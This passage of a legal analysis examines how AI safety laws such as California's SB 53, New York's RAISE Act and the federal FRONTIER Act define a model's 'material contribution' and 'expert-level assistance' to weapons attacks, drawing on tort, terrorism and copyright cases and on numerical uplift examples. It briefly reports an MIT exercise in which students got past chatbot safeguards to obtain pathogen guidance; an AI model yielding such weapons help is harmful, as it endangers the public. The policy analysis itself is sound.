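The phrase closest to SB 53's, "materially contributed," comes from British law. John Wardlaw worked for eight years in a Scottish foundry and developed a lung disease from silica dust. Most of the dust came from a pneumatic hammer, and nobody then knew how to prevent that. The rest came from grinding machines whose extraction pipes the employer had allowed to clog. Wardlaw couldn't show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the grinders. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for him anyway because that dust had materially contributed to his disease. Lord Reid treated any contribution as material unless it was negligible.

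In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Doctors could not tell whose asbestos was responsible, so the workers, unlike Wardlaw, could not prove that any one employer had contributed to the *disease*. The House of Lords held each employer liable for materially increasing the *risk* of it. California's Supreme Court had reached a comparable result for asbestos cancers in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), where it described the substantial-factor standard as requiring only a contribution that is more than negligible or theoretical.

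Canada's Supreme Court limited the idea much more strictly in *Clements v. Clements* (2012). A man was driving an overloaded motorcycle too fast, with his wife on the back, when a nail fell out of the rear tyre and the bike crashed. She suffered a severe brain injury, and nobody could determine whether a lighter load and a lower speed would have prevented it. The trial judge held the husband liable because he had materially contributed to the risk. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial under the but-for test. It said a plaintiff could rely on a contribution to risk only if she would have escaped injury but for the negligence of two or more wrongdoers and could not show which of them was responsible. The exception didn't apply to the husband because he was the only negligent party. An attack might come closer to meeting it if investigators could not tell which of three companies' models had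 supplied the vital help.

### Two attackers in numbers

Two hypothetical groups illustrate how far these tests differ. The first group's chance of carrying out an attack large enough to count is 2 per cent without the model and 3 per cent with it. The second group's chance rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. In both cases, the model's help is of expert quality and not publicly available, and every other part of each definition is met.

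Now imagine 1,000 attempts by groups like the first. Without the model, 20 succeed. With it, 30 succeed, so 10 of the 30 successes are owed to the model. Among 1,000 attempts by groups like the second, successes rise from 1 to 10, and the model accounts for 9 of the 10. If *p0* is the chance of success without the model and *p1* the chance with it, then *N* attempts produce *N* × *p1* successes, of which *N* × (*p1* − *p0*) are extra. Dividing the second number by the first removes *N*:

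*share of successful attacks owed to the model = (p1 − p0) / p1*

*first group: (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.03 = 1/3*

*second group: (0.01 − 0.001) / 0.01 = 9/10*

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Without further evidence about a particular attack, the but-for test therefore requires a share above one half, meaning the model must more than double the attacker's chance. Only the second group's attack passes this test.

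| Wording | From 2% to 3% (share: one third) | From 0.1% to 1% (share: nine tenths) |
|---|---|---|
| Early SB 1047: "significantly more difficult to cause without" the model | Arguable: one success in 50 attempts without it, one in 33 with it | Yes: one success in 1,000 attempts without it, one in 100 with it |
| SB 1047, June 2024: "caused or enabled" | Probably | Yes |
| SB 1047, final text: "caused or materially enabled" | No if judges apply the but-for test; otherwise arguable | Yes |
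| RAISE Act, early print: "substantially easier or more likely" | Arguable; yes if any rise in likelihood is enough | Yes |
| RAISE Act as first passed: substantial factor, probable consequence, preventability | Probably not a substantial factor if but-for applies | A substantial factor; the other two conditions depend on facts that the percentages don't show |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act: "materially contribute" | Probably, if any more-than-trivial contribution is enough | Yes |

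The wordings lead to different results only in the first group's case, yet that group's model does slightly more damage. Over 1,000 attempts, it adds ten successful attacks (an uplift of 1 percentage point), while the second group's model adds nine (0.9 points). Even with the model, the second group is less likely to succeed than the first group is without it.

A but-for threshold gives even stranger results when the attackers are competent. Suppose a model raises a well-equipped group's chance of success from 60 to 95 per cent. The uplift is 35 percentage points, but the model's share of the resulting chance is only 37 per cent, so this group's attack fails the test that the second group's attack passed. No group that starts above 50 per cent can pass, because its chance cannot double. The share may be the right measure for a court deciding who should pay for a past attack, but a legislature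 that wants to prevent attacks should care more about how many extra attacks a model causes.

The formula also assumes that the model never ruins an attack that would otherwise have worked. Models make mistakes, so suppose bad advice spoils 6 of the first group's original 20 successes, leaving 14. If 30 attempts still succeed in total, 16 of them needed the model. That is just over half, so the case now passes the but-for test. The success rates alone therefore give only a minimum for the model's share.

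### Which test "materially contribute" resembles

SB 53's wording is closest to *Bonnington*. The developer's activity must "materially contribute to the death of" the victims or to their serious injury, so it must contribute to the harm itself, not merely to the risk of it. On Lord Reid's view, any contribution that is more than trivial would be enough, and both groups' attacks would count. The history of the RAISE Act modestly supports this reading. New York had a substantial-factor test in its own statutes and replaced it with California's phrase, although the aim of matching California is enough to explain that change, whatever legislators thought about causation.

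An AI-assisted attack looks more like *Fairchild* than Wardlaw's case. Wardlaw's disease got worse as dust from each source built up in his lungs, whereas an attack usually succeeds or fails, and a model's advice changes the odds. But SB 53 deals with those odds separately, by requiring a "foreseeable and material risk" that the contribution will occur, so a developer assessing a model before release can take probabilities into account without *Fairchild*'s special rule.

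A California judge would start with the state's own substantial-factor cases, which point both ways. *Rutherford* sets a low bar, but the usual jury instruction brings back the but-for test. The judge might also borrow from securities law, in which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Applied to SB 53, that would mean asking whether the model's help would matter to someone deciding how dangerous the model is, which is a higher bar than "not trivial". Criminal and anti-terrorism law use another phrase, "substantial assistance", which has its own line of cases.

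The most likely reading is that the contribution must be more than trivial but need not be a but-for cause. That reading would cover the first group's attack, as well as an attack by someone who relied on the model at an important step but could have managed without it. The Assembly committee worried about this second kind of case in June 2024.

### The complaint that the words are too vague

From the start, opponents of SB 1047 criticized its standards as unclear. The trade group Chamber of Progress, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, called the certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable". The committee's staff partly agreed. They wrote that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but that the bill's use of it in so many definitions arguably raised concerns about how to interpret them. The same complaint applies to "materially", which was added to the bill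 later.

Supporters replied that businesses already operate under such terms. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that everyone has a duty to take reasonable care and can be sued for damages if they don't, and it argues that the bill was clearer than existing law. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. No statute tells drivers exactly how far to stay behind a lorry in the rain, yet few people consider negligence law unworkable.

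But negligence law became usable because judges decided thousands of cases, and these acts will produce very few, so it may be a long time before a court has to interpret "materially contribute". The amended RAISE Act gives injured people no right to sue for violations and leaves enforcement to New York's attorney general. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that the law does not create "any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

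Until then, developers will largely decide what the phrase means when they write their frameworks. Their legal risk in doing so is fairly low under New York's act, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts any statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. A company could probably defend a but-for reading that leaves out models like the first group's. The vagueness that industry complained about in 2024 may now hurt the public more than developers.

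A legislature could replace "materially" with a number, for instance by covering any model that at least doubles an attacker's chance of success. Such a rule would exclude the first group and every attacker whose chance of success without the model is already above 50 per cent. It would also require developers to measure very small probabilities. A tester would need about 10,000 attempts to observe even ten successes at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

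## How criminal and terrorism law define assistance

Congress made it a crime to help with someone else's attack long before anyone drafted an AI bill. Phrases from the older statutes, such as "expert advice or assistance" and "substantial assistance", are harder to reuse in AI laws than they appear, because liability under those statutes depends on what the helper knew or wanted. The definitions in SB 53 and the laws modelled on it have no such requirement.

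### Material support: training and expert advice

Sections 2339A and 2339B of title 18 of the federal code punish people who provide "material support or resources" for terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support* describes them as central to the Justice Department's terrorism prosecutions. Both use the definition in the U.S. Code (2022), which covers any property or service except medicine and religious materials, and gives examples including cash, lodging and explosives. Unlike "materially" in SB 53, which seems to set a minimum amount, "material" here sets none, so even a night's lodging counts.

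Two of the examples, "training" and "expert advice or assistance", concern know-how. "Training" means teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". For example, teaching someone to bring a boat into harbour at night imparts a specific skill, while explaining why boats float imparts general knowledge. "Expert advice or assistance" means advice or help derived from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. According to the Congressional Research Service, the USA PATRIOT Act added the expert-advice example in 2001, and the definitions date from 2004. By then, federal courts in California had found the undefined terms too vague.

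Sections 2339A and 2339B require different mental states. Under 2339A, the helper must know or intend that someone will use the support to prepare or carry out one of a list of crimes, which includes the biological and chemical weapons offences. Section 2339B covers support to foreign organisations that the State Department has designated as terrorist. *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* requires the helper to know of the designation or know that the group engages in terrorism. The helper doesn't have to know of or want a planned attack. Someone who teaches bookkeeping to such a group can therefore go to prison for up to 20 years.

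### Teaching weapon-making and assisting weapons programmes

Section 842(p) comes closer to what a chatbot might do. It covers teaching people, or distributing information on, how to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes it, the teacher must either intend that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence or know that the person receiving it intends to. Someone who posts instructions for strangers doesn't know who is reading, so the section will usually cover him only if he intends that use.

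The section has no exception for public information. Congress took three successive terms to pass it, partly because of worries about free speech. In the 1990s, a Justice Department report strengthened the case for the bill by finding that terrorists' "cookbooks" were easy to get. Under SB 53, by contrast, easy availability is a reason to leave information out of the definition.

The weapons statutes contain their own assistance clauses, which come from treaties. In the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, states promise not to assist anyone "in any way" with what the treaty forbids. Section 229 makes it a crime for individuals to knowingly assist a chemical weapons offence. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits assisting states, groups of states and international organisations. Section 175 is somewhat broader, making it a crime to knowingly assist "a foreign state or any organization"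 with a biological weapon. That wording doesn't cover helping a lone attacker, so prosecutors would need to use section 2339A or the general law of aiding and abetting.

| Law | Help that counts | Required state of mind | Must an attack happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2339A | Any property or service, including training and expert advice | Knowing or intending its use in a listed crime | No |
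| 18 U.S.C. 2339B | The same, to a designated foreign organisation | Knowing of the designation or of the group's terrorism | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching or information on making or using a weapon | Intending its use in a violent crime, or knowing that the recipient intends this | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 175 and 229 | Assistance with a biological or chemical weapon | Knowledge | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 2333(d)(2), civil suits | Substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism | Knowing and culpable participation | Yes |
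| SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk | Expert-level assistance from a model | None; the risk must be foreseeable and material | No |

### Aiding and abetting, from a burglar's partner to Twitter

The civil suits in the table rest on the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act of 2016. It lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", if a designated foreign organisation committed, planned or authorised the attack. Congress did not define the quoted words but pointed courts to *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a case about a burglar.

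An appeals court in Washington held Linda Hamilton liable for the death of Michael Halberstam, whom Bernard Welch murdered during a break-in. Hamilton wasn't there and apparently knew nothing of the murder. But she had lived with Welch for five years, during which he went out most evenings, came home with antiques and jewellery, and melted some of the metal into ingots in their garage. She kept his books, which recorded payments from customers but none to suppliers. The court reasoned that she had knowingly helped Welch turn stolen goods into usable wealth, and that violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary.

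The court required that a wrongful act cause an injury, that the helper be generally aware of her part in something illegal, and that she knowingly give substantial help. It listed six factors for deciding whether help is substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, her relation to the wrongdoer, her state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

Forty years later, in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court applied this framework to companies with billions of users. A gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS, and one victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. The family alleged that ISIS recruited and raised money on the platforms, that recommendation algorithms spread its videos, and that the companies knew this and removed too little ISIS content.

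All nine justices ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas weighed knowledge and the size of the help together, requiring more proof of a guilty mind when the help is weak and less when it is direct and extraordinary. The companies' help was remote from the attack. Their algorithms matched ISIS content to likely viewers just as they matched cooking videos, and the family never alleged that the gunman had used the platforms. The companies had also failed to stop ISIS, but a failure to act seldom counts as assistance unless a separate duty requires action. Otherwise, Thomas warned, a phone company might be liable for every drug deal its customers arrange by phone.

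In a passage that matters for weapons, the opinion left open the possibility that a seller might offer "such dangerous wares" that supplying them to a terrorist group would amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. Justice Jackson added that the decision was narrow and that its general principles might not apply in other settings. An article in Lawfare criticised the Court for "effectively rewriting the statute" by replacing *Halberstam* with a new standard.

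### Gun makers, a pharmacy and an internet provider

In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court extended the same reasoning to physical products. Mexico alleged that seven American gun manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling illegally to traffickers for the drug cartels. The justices rejected the claim, again unanimously. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, not to dealers, and Mexico hadn't named the bad dealers or shown that the companies knew who they were. Justice Kagan wrote that an ordinary merchant doesn't become an accomplice simply by knowing that some buyers will misuse her goods.

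She contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), which concerned a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor. A typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, or 300 to 360 times as much morphine. The pharmacy offered him discounts, pressed him to buy and continued after official warnings. It cultivated one customer whose orders made sense only if he was breaking the law, which goes further than selling a dangerous product to the public.

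In *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case from March 2026, the Supreme Court gave less weight to knowledge (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Over about two years, Cox, an internet provider with some six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that people were using its connections to pirate music. According to Sony, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy in that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed, with seven justices holding that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it.

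Since 1971, courts had often held people liable for someone else's copyright infringement if they knew about it and "materially contributed" to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, concludes that the *Cox* majority seemingly rejected this standard. SB 53's definition uses the same phrase but doesn't require knowledge. *Cox* doesn't control how a California court reads a state safety law, but it shows how reluctant the justices are to hold the provider of a general service responsible, even for infringement it knew about and materially contributed to.

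Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's rule. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can infer intent from near-certain knowledge. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person, the law can treat him as intending to help, even if he would rather nobody got hurt. In her view Cox was not liable because a notice identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, might have used to infringe copyright.

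The law firm Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* (2026) mentions possible implications for generative AI services. The developer of a general-purpose model seems safe from liability under the majority's test, because the model has many lawful uses. Sotomayor's reasoning would protect an AI company less than it protected Cox, because a company that stores its users' conversations can often see what each account asked for.

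### Instructions as speech

The First Amendment may protect help that consists of words. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American human rights group wanted to teach two designated organisations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. Six justices held that the government could prohibit this under section 2339B because the lessons imparted a specific skill or drew on specialised knowledge, even though the teachers opposed violence. Chief Justice Roberts argued that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for attacks and make the group look legitimate. Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, would have required the speaker to know or intend that the help would assist the group's terrorism.

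Unlike the teachers in that case, who had chosen their students, the publisher in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) sold its book to anybody. A hired killer had followed the book, a manual for contract killers, when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting. A federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed, because the First Amendment does not protect detailed instructions that a publisher provides in order to help murderers. The publisher later settled.

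*Rice* has limited value as a precedent against AI companies because the publisher conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book. No AI developer is likely to concede that. The court also cautioned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability that rests only on foreseeable misuse, or on knowledge that misuse is possible. A law that made developers pay damages whenever a foreseeable risk came true would face this objection, if a model's output counts as speech. SB 53's definition also rests on foreseeability, but the law mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so a First Amendment challenge to it would more likely be about compelled speech.

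### One model under both kinds of law

Suppose a company has 100 million users. Its research suggests that about ten of them want to carry out a chemical attack, but it can't tell which ten. Testers find that the model would give such people expert-level help they could not get elsewhere, and that this creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths. SB 53's definition covers that risk, but on these facts the company has not aided and abetted anyone, because it is like Kagan's ordinary merchant. It also hasn't committed a material-support offence, because nobody at the company knows or intends that a particular user will carry out an attack.

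Now suppose one user types out his plan. Monitoring software flags the account, and an employee reads the conversation but leaves the account open because the man pays for the most expensive subscription. The model helps him for three more weeks, and he carries out the attack. Several of *Halberstam*'s factors now count against the company: the nature of the crime, the amount of help, its duration and, above all, the state of mind. The company was still absent from the attack, and the man was still only its customer. But unlike Cox and the gun makers, it knew who he was and what he wanted to do. A prosecutor could also consider charges under section 2339A and the knowledge version of 842(p). SB 53's definition, by contrast, already applied before the employee read the conversation.

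Older laws can also be broader. Section 842(p) covers a man who hates his neighbours and posts instructions for a weapon, hoping that a stranger will use them. It applies because of his intent, even if he copied the instructions from a library book and half the steps are wrong. The same text from a model would fall outside SB 53's definition on several grounds, since the help would be neither expert-level nor new and would probably not contribute to any deaths.

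*Taamneh*'s point about independent duties could connect the two kinds of law. If a large developer promises in its framework to close the accounts of users who seek help with weapons, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise. A victim might argue that this gives the developer the duty to act that the social media companies in *Taamneh* didn't have. That argument would probably not be enough alone, because the Supreme Court added that even a duty to remove ISIS would not have turned the companies' distant inaction into knowing and substantial assistance.

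### Whether a model's output is the developer's act

The best reason to think that *Taamneh* protects AI companies less than social media companies is that a chatbot's answer comes from the developer's own system, often running on computers the developer controls, whereas Twitter carried messages written by its users. The developer also trained the model, chose which kinds of request it should refuse and charged for access. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

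The opposing view is that the model is a tool the user operates. No employee chose the words of the answer, and a different prompt would have produced different words. Similarly, a company that sells drafting software doesn't draw its customers' buildings. This argument is stronger when people download a model and run it on their own machines, because the developer then takes no part in producing the answer.

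Even if a court treated the output as the company's act, it would still need to find that the company had the required knowledge. Courts can attribute employees' knowledge to a company, but a model is not an employee, and no one at the company learns of a customer's plan just because the customer types it into a chatbot. A prosecutor without a human witness like the employee above would have a difficult case.

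SB 53's wording mostly avoids this dispute because it attributes the assistance to the *model* and attributes only activities such as deployment to the developer. The developer plainly deployed the model, whoever authored its answer. The dispute would return if a legislature replaced this wording with "aids and abets".

### The case for borrowing the old definitions, and the case against

AI laws could most usefully borrow the distinction between a specific skill and general knowledge. This would help keep ordinary science teaching outside those laws. It is also easier to test whether a model teaches someone to carry out a procedure than whether it contributes "materially" to a hypothetical attack. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court found the wording of this distinction clear enough for the activities the plaintiffs had planned, though it accepted that harder cases might arise.

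Terrorism law's "expert advice or assistance" would be a poor replacement for SB 53's "expert-level assistance" because it is defined by the source of the advice rather than its quality. Advice qualifies if it derives from scientific knowledge, as almost everything a model produces about chemistry does, including the answer to a homework question. Such a broad definition can work in terrorism law because prosecutors must also prove what the defendant knew about the recipient or the crime. Without that requirement, it would cover ordinary chemistry tutoring.

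"Substantial assistance" would fit even less well. Since *Taamneh*, a court must consider the helper's state of mind before deciding how much help is substantial, because a more culpable state of mind can make up for less help, and vice versa. A legislature that copied the phrase into a law about risk would leave out the state-of-mind half of the test.

An AI law could also copy criminal law's knowledge requirement and give developers duties only when they know that a user is planning an attack. That would suit the critics of SB 1047 who wanted the user to bear responsibility. But such a law would do almost nothing before release, when a model has no customers, and after release it would reward companies that avoided looking at how people used their models. Requiring knowledge or intent makes sense when a court is deciding whom to punish and, for some claims, who should pay damages. Safety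 regulation often has no such requirement. For example, federal rules require American plants that hold large quantities of toxic chemicals to file risk management plans, whether or not the owners intend a leak.

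## Whose abilities the assistance is measured against

A safety law can ignore what a developer knew about a customer's plans, but it is harder to ignore what the customer could already do, because the same answer may make an attack possible for one person and add nothing to what another knows. Drafters have to distinguish who receives the help, how good the help is, and who could have found it without the model. In the washing-machine story, the owner receives the help, the advice is as good as a repairer's, and anyone with the manual could have found it.

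SB 1047 set a standard only for who could have found the information without the model. That standard, an "ordinary person," appears in the exclusion for public information and does not describe the attacker. Suppose a model gives a team of specialists a fact from a technical archive that ordinary people can't get into, but the team already has a copy of the archive. The exclusion would not have applied, even though the team learned nothing. The developer would have had to argue instead that its model had not "materially enabled" the attack.

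SB 53 sets a standard for the quality of the help, "expert-level assistance", but doesn't mention the recipient. Its exclusion for "publicly accessible" information also drops the reference to an "ordinary person". New York and Illinois copied this wording, so none of the three state laws specifies a reference actor, the kind of person whose abilities the help is measured against. The early print of the RAISE Act, with its "substantially easier or more likely" test, measured the help against the actual attacker's abilities. That test can be applied after an attack, but a developer testing a model before release would have had to guess who the attacker would be.

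### Three readings of "expert-level"

The undefined phrase "expert-level" could mean at least three things: help as good as an expert would give (the *quality reading*), help that lets a novice do the job as well as an expert (the *performance reading*), or help that an expert would find useful (the *usefulness reading*).

The chatbot that told the owner which filter to open meets only the quality reading, because a professional repairer would have given him the same advice. It doesn't meet the other readings, because his chance of success rose to 70 per cent, well short of the repairer's 98, and she would have learned nothing from the answer.

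Two imaginary models show how the readings apply to weapons. The "tutor" explains established methods, answers follow-up questions and catches mistakes, but offers nothing that specialists don't already know. The "consultant" solves problems that specialists are stuck on, but only trained people can follow its answers. The table gives each recipient's chance of completing one difficult technical stage of an attack. A typical specialist working alone has a 50 per cent chance.

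| Model and recipient | Chance without and with the model | Quality reading | Performance reading | Usefulness reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor, person without training | 0%, 10% | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Tutor, science graduate | 15%, 50% | Met | Met, if a graduate counts as a novice | Not met |
| Tutor, well-funded team of specialists | 70%, 70% | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Consultant, person without training | 0%, 0% | Doubtful | Not met | Doubtful |
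| Consultant, science graduate | 15%, 25% | Met | Not met | Met |
| Consultant, well-funded team of specialists | 70%, 90% | Met | Not met | Met |

The readings can agree only in the row where the consultant advises someone without training, and only if a court decides that advice the recipient can't follow isn't "assistance".

The most worrying disagreement is over the tutor's help to the person without training. That person could not have completed the stage without the model, so its help passes even the strict but-for test. Yet the performance reading excludes this help because the person still performs far worse than an expert, and the usefulness reading excludes it because an expert would already have known everything the tutor taught. The performance reading also excludes all of the consultant's help to the specialists, who were already above the expert level.

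The quality reading has the opposite fault. It covers help that makes no difference, such as when the tutor lectures specialists on their own subject. This fault matters less because the developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, and such lectures add nothing.

A recipient's level of skill also depends on the task. An attack takes several kinds of knowledge, and a team of excellent chemists may have nobody who understands electronics. Help with electronics could then be more useful to the team than any help with chemistry. The word "expert" is also vague, since it could mean someone with a new doctorate or one of the few people who have spent a career on the problem.

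### What California's legislators meant

The grammar of SB 53 favours the quality reading, because "expert-level" describes the assistance the model provides. The best evidence of what legislators had in mind is *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, just before the final votes. The committee wrote that each type of conduct in the definition was a capability that, before frontier models, "would have required expert-level knowledge". On this account, the model replaces an expert whom the attacker would otherwise have needed, which fits the quality reading and suggests that the committee was thinking mainly of attackers who were not experts themselves.

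The committee's examples are less consistent. It described an MIT classroom exercise in which students looked at whether chatbots could help people without specialised training make dangerous pathogens. Within an hour, the students had got past the safeguards and obtained detailed guidance. The committee was worried about "untrained malicious actors", but the exercise showed only that people could get this guidance, not whether anyone could use it. The exercise is therefore better evidence for a concern about the quality of the help than for a concern about novices performing like experts.

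For chemical weapons, the committee cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity. Within six hours it proposed 40,000 possible chemical agents. A list of molecules is useful mainly to people who know how to make them, so this example fits the usefulness reading. The experiment also used a specialised system, whereas SB 53 regulates general-purpose ones. The committee's comparison with search engines also fits the usefulness reading, because it involves a "previously unknown" pathogen, which most experts couldn't make either.

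California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but this one is imperfect evidence. Its explanation of the definition still refers to damage to "rights in money or property", a phrase already removed from the bill, so the staff may have written that passage for an earlier draft. The committee also tied the definition to "marginal risk", which an expert group convened by the governor had recommended that policymakers focus on. Marginal risk is the risk that models add to what older technologies such as search engines already pose. That baseline compares tools but does not specify who is using them.

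The quality reading is probably right, but it has a practical drawback. According to the same analysis, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already exceeded human experts on some tests of programming and reasoning. If most of a frontier model's answers about science are as good as an expert's, "expert-level" excludes very little, and the clause has to rely mostly on "materially" to limit what counts. Some readers already treat "expert-level" as dispensable. The law firm Goodwin (2025) left out any standard of quality when it summarised the clause as a model "aiding in the creation or release" of a weapon.

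### How the FRONTIER Act replaces the phrase

The U.S. House of Representatives' version of the federal bill drops "expert-level" from the weapons clause. The clause instead covers "assistance that is not publicly available", regardless of its quality or who receives it.

The change was probably made in the seven weeks between the June discussion draft and the July bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) found that the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched the state laws. The only difference it reported was the missing words "single incident", and it reported none in the weapons clause. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) found that the draft took some of its transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from SB 53. The date is uncertain because neither compared the weapons clause word by word. But the July bill put "single incident"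 back, which shows that the drafters were revising this definition. The new weapons wording was therefore probably deliberate.

The sponsors' published summaries and statements do not explain the new wording. The June summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists "catastrophic risk" only as a term that the draft defines, and her office's July summary paraphrases the new wording without explaining it. All six sponsors made statements for Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), but none discussed whose abilities should count.

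Rep. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Perhaps the drafters thought public availability would be easier to check than expertise, though that is a guess. Outside commentators may have missed the change too. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* compares the June draft with the July bill in detail but doesn't mention the new weapons wording.

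Read literally, the new phrase could limit the weapons clause to models that a company keeps to itself. Once a company sells access to a model, any member of the public can subscribe, so the model's help is publicly available. Trahan's July summary avoids this problem by adding a word, "assistance not *otherwise* publicly available", and a court would very likely read the bill the same way. It is less clear whether help counts as publicly available if a rival company's model also gives it. The bill's separate exclusion for public information does not count foundation models as a public source, but the weapons clause has no such limit.

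The effect on novices depends on what "assistance" means. If it means the information in the answer, the tutor falls outside the clause, because everything it teaches is already in print. If it means the service of explaining, answering questions and correcting mistakes, the clause covers the tutor, because the public has no other source of patient coaching in weapon-making. The bill gives the service reading some support, because it already excludes publicly accessible "information" and the new phrase would be largely redundant if it also referred only to information. This support is limited, because the exclusion applies to the whole definition and would still have some purpose if the weapons clause concerned only information.

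If courts chose the information reading, the federal bill would cover the unpublished facts that experts mostly need but not the explanations of published material that novices mostly need. The tutor could then raise the graduate's chance from 15 to 50 per cent without creating a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, while the consultant's original solutions would still count.

When the people being helped are experts, the federal wording also covers simple but secret help that might not qualify as "expert-level", such as a crude, unpublished shortcut that saves a team of specialists a month. The shortcut's quality wouldn't matter as long as the developer's activity contributed materially to the deaths.

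### Arguments over naming a reference actor

In the 2024 debate over SB 1047, critics of the bill's "ordinary person" wording feared that courts would assume such a person knows very little, and that a developer could then be held liable because its model had explained basic technical facts. Defenders replied that the exclusion depended on what an ordinary person could access, which is far more than that person already knows. They added that smaller AI models, which the bill did not cover, had made most published knowledge easy to access.

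Critics also thought it unfair to treat a model differently from a gifted lecturer whose free videos one viewer misuses. Defenders answered that a model is more like a private tutor who helps one student with his own project. That answer is good for a long conversation about a particular plan but weaker for a single general question.

The main argument for naming a reference actor is that developers have to test their models on somebody. Executive Order 14110 named "non-experts", but SB 53 lets each large developer set its own thresholds. A company could adopt the usefulness reading, test the tutor on specialists, find that they learned nothing, and report that the model posed no catastrophic risk from weapons assistance. Its report might be accurate about the specialists but give the public no information about novices. Bullock makes the related complaint that companies can comply with SB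 53 by publishing documents that meet the formal requirements but contain little information, and he gives xAI's framework as an example.

The difficulty is that any single choice leaves out a real danger. A law that named novices would miss the consultant, and a law that named experts would miss the tutor. Which omission is worse depends on how many people of each kind would attempt an attack. Suppose 50 people without training and two specialist teams try, and multiply the number of attempts by the increase in the chance of completing the technical stage:

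*tutor, people without training: 50 × 0.10 = 5 extra completions*

*consultant, specialist teams: 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 extra completions*

The tutor looks more than 12 times as dangerous as the consultant. But if each completed stage led to an attack, and the specialists' attacks killed 20 times as many people, the consultant would cause more deaths. Legislators don't know any of these numbers. That is a reason not to write one kind of attacker into a statute, but it doesn't justify letting each developer choose the group that makes its model look safest.

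A better rule would require developers to report results for novices and specialists separately. The FRONTIER Act would let officials do this without amending the definition. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including how they identify their risk thresholds. Those requirements could specify the test groups, though the bill doesn't require this. New York's Department of Financial Services has some rulemaking power under the RAISE Act and might try something similar, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

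## The exclusion for publicly accessible information

Developers train frontier models on a large share of the world's published science, so much of what a model tells an attacker will already be published. The public-information exclusion removes that material from the definition. It is the legal counterpart of the counterfactual baseline, since it counts only what the model adds to what is already available. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the exclusion limited that bill's coverage to "marginal risks" and left out weapons "cookbooks" that anyone can find with a search engine.

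The result of this subtraction can differ a lot from a real person's uplift. Suppose a model gives a man a list of facts about one technical stage of an attack. Some are in a popular textbook, some are in a report that only one university library holds, and the rest are in no public source. Without the model, he would have read neither the textbook nor the report, and his chance of completing the stage would be 1 per cent. The textbook facts alone would raise that chance to 2 per cent, the facts from the textbook and the report together to 4 per cent, and the model's full list to 5 per cent.

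*his actual uplift: 5 − 1 = 4 percentage points*

*after subtracting the textbook: 5 − 2 = 3 points*

*after subtracting the textbook and the report: 5 − 4 = 1 point*

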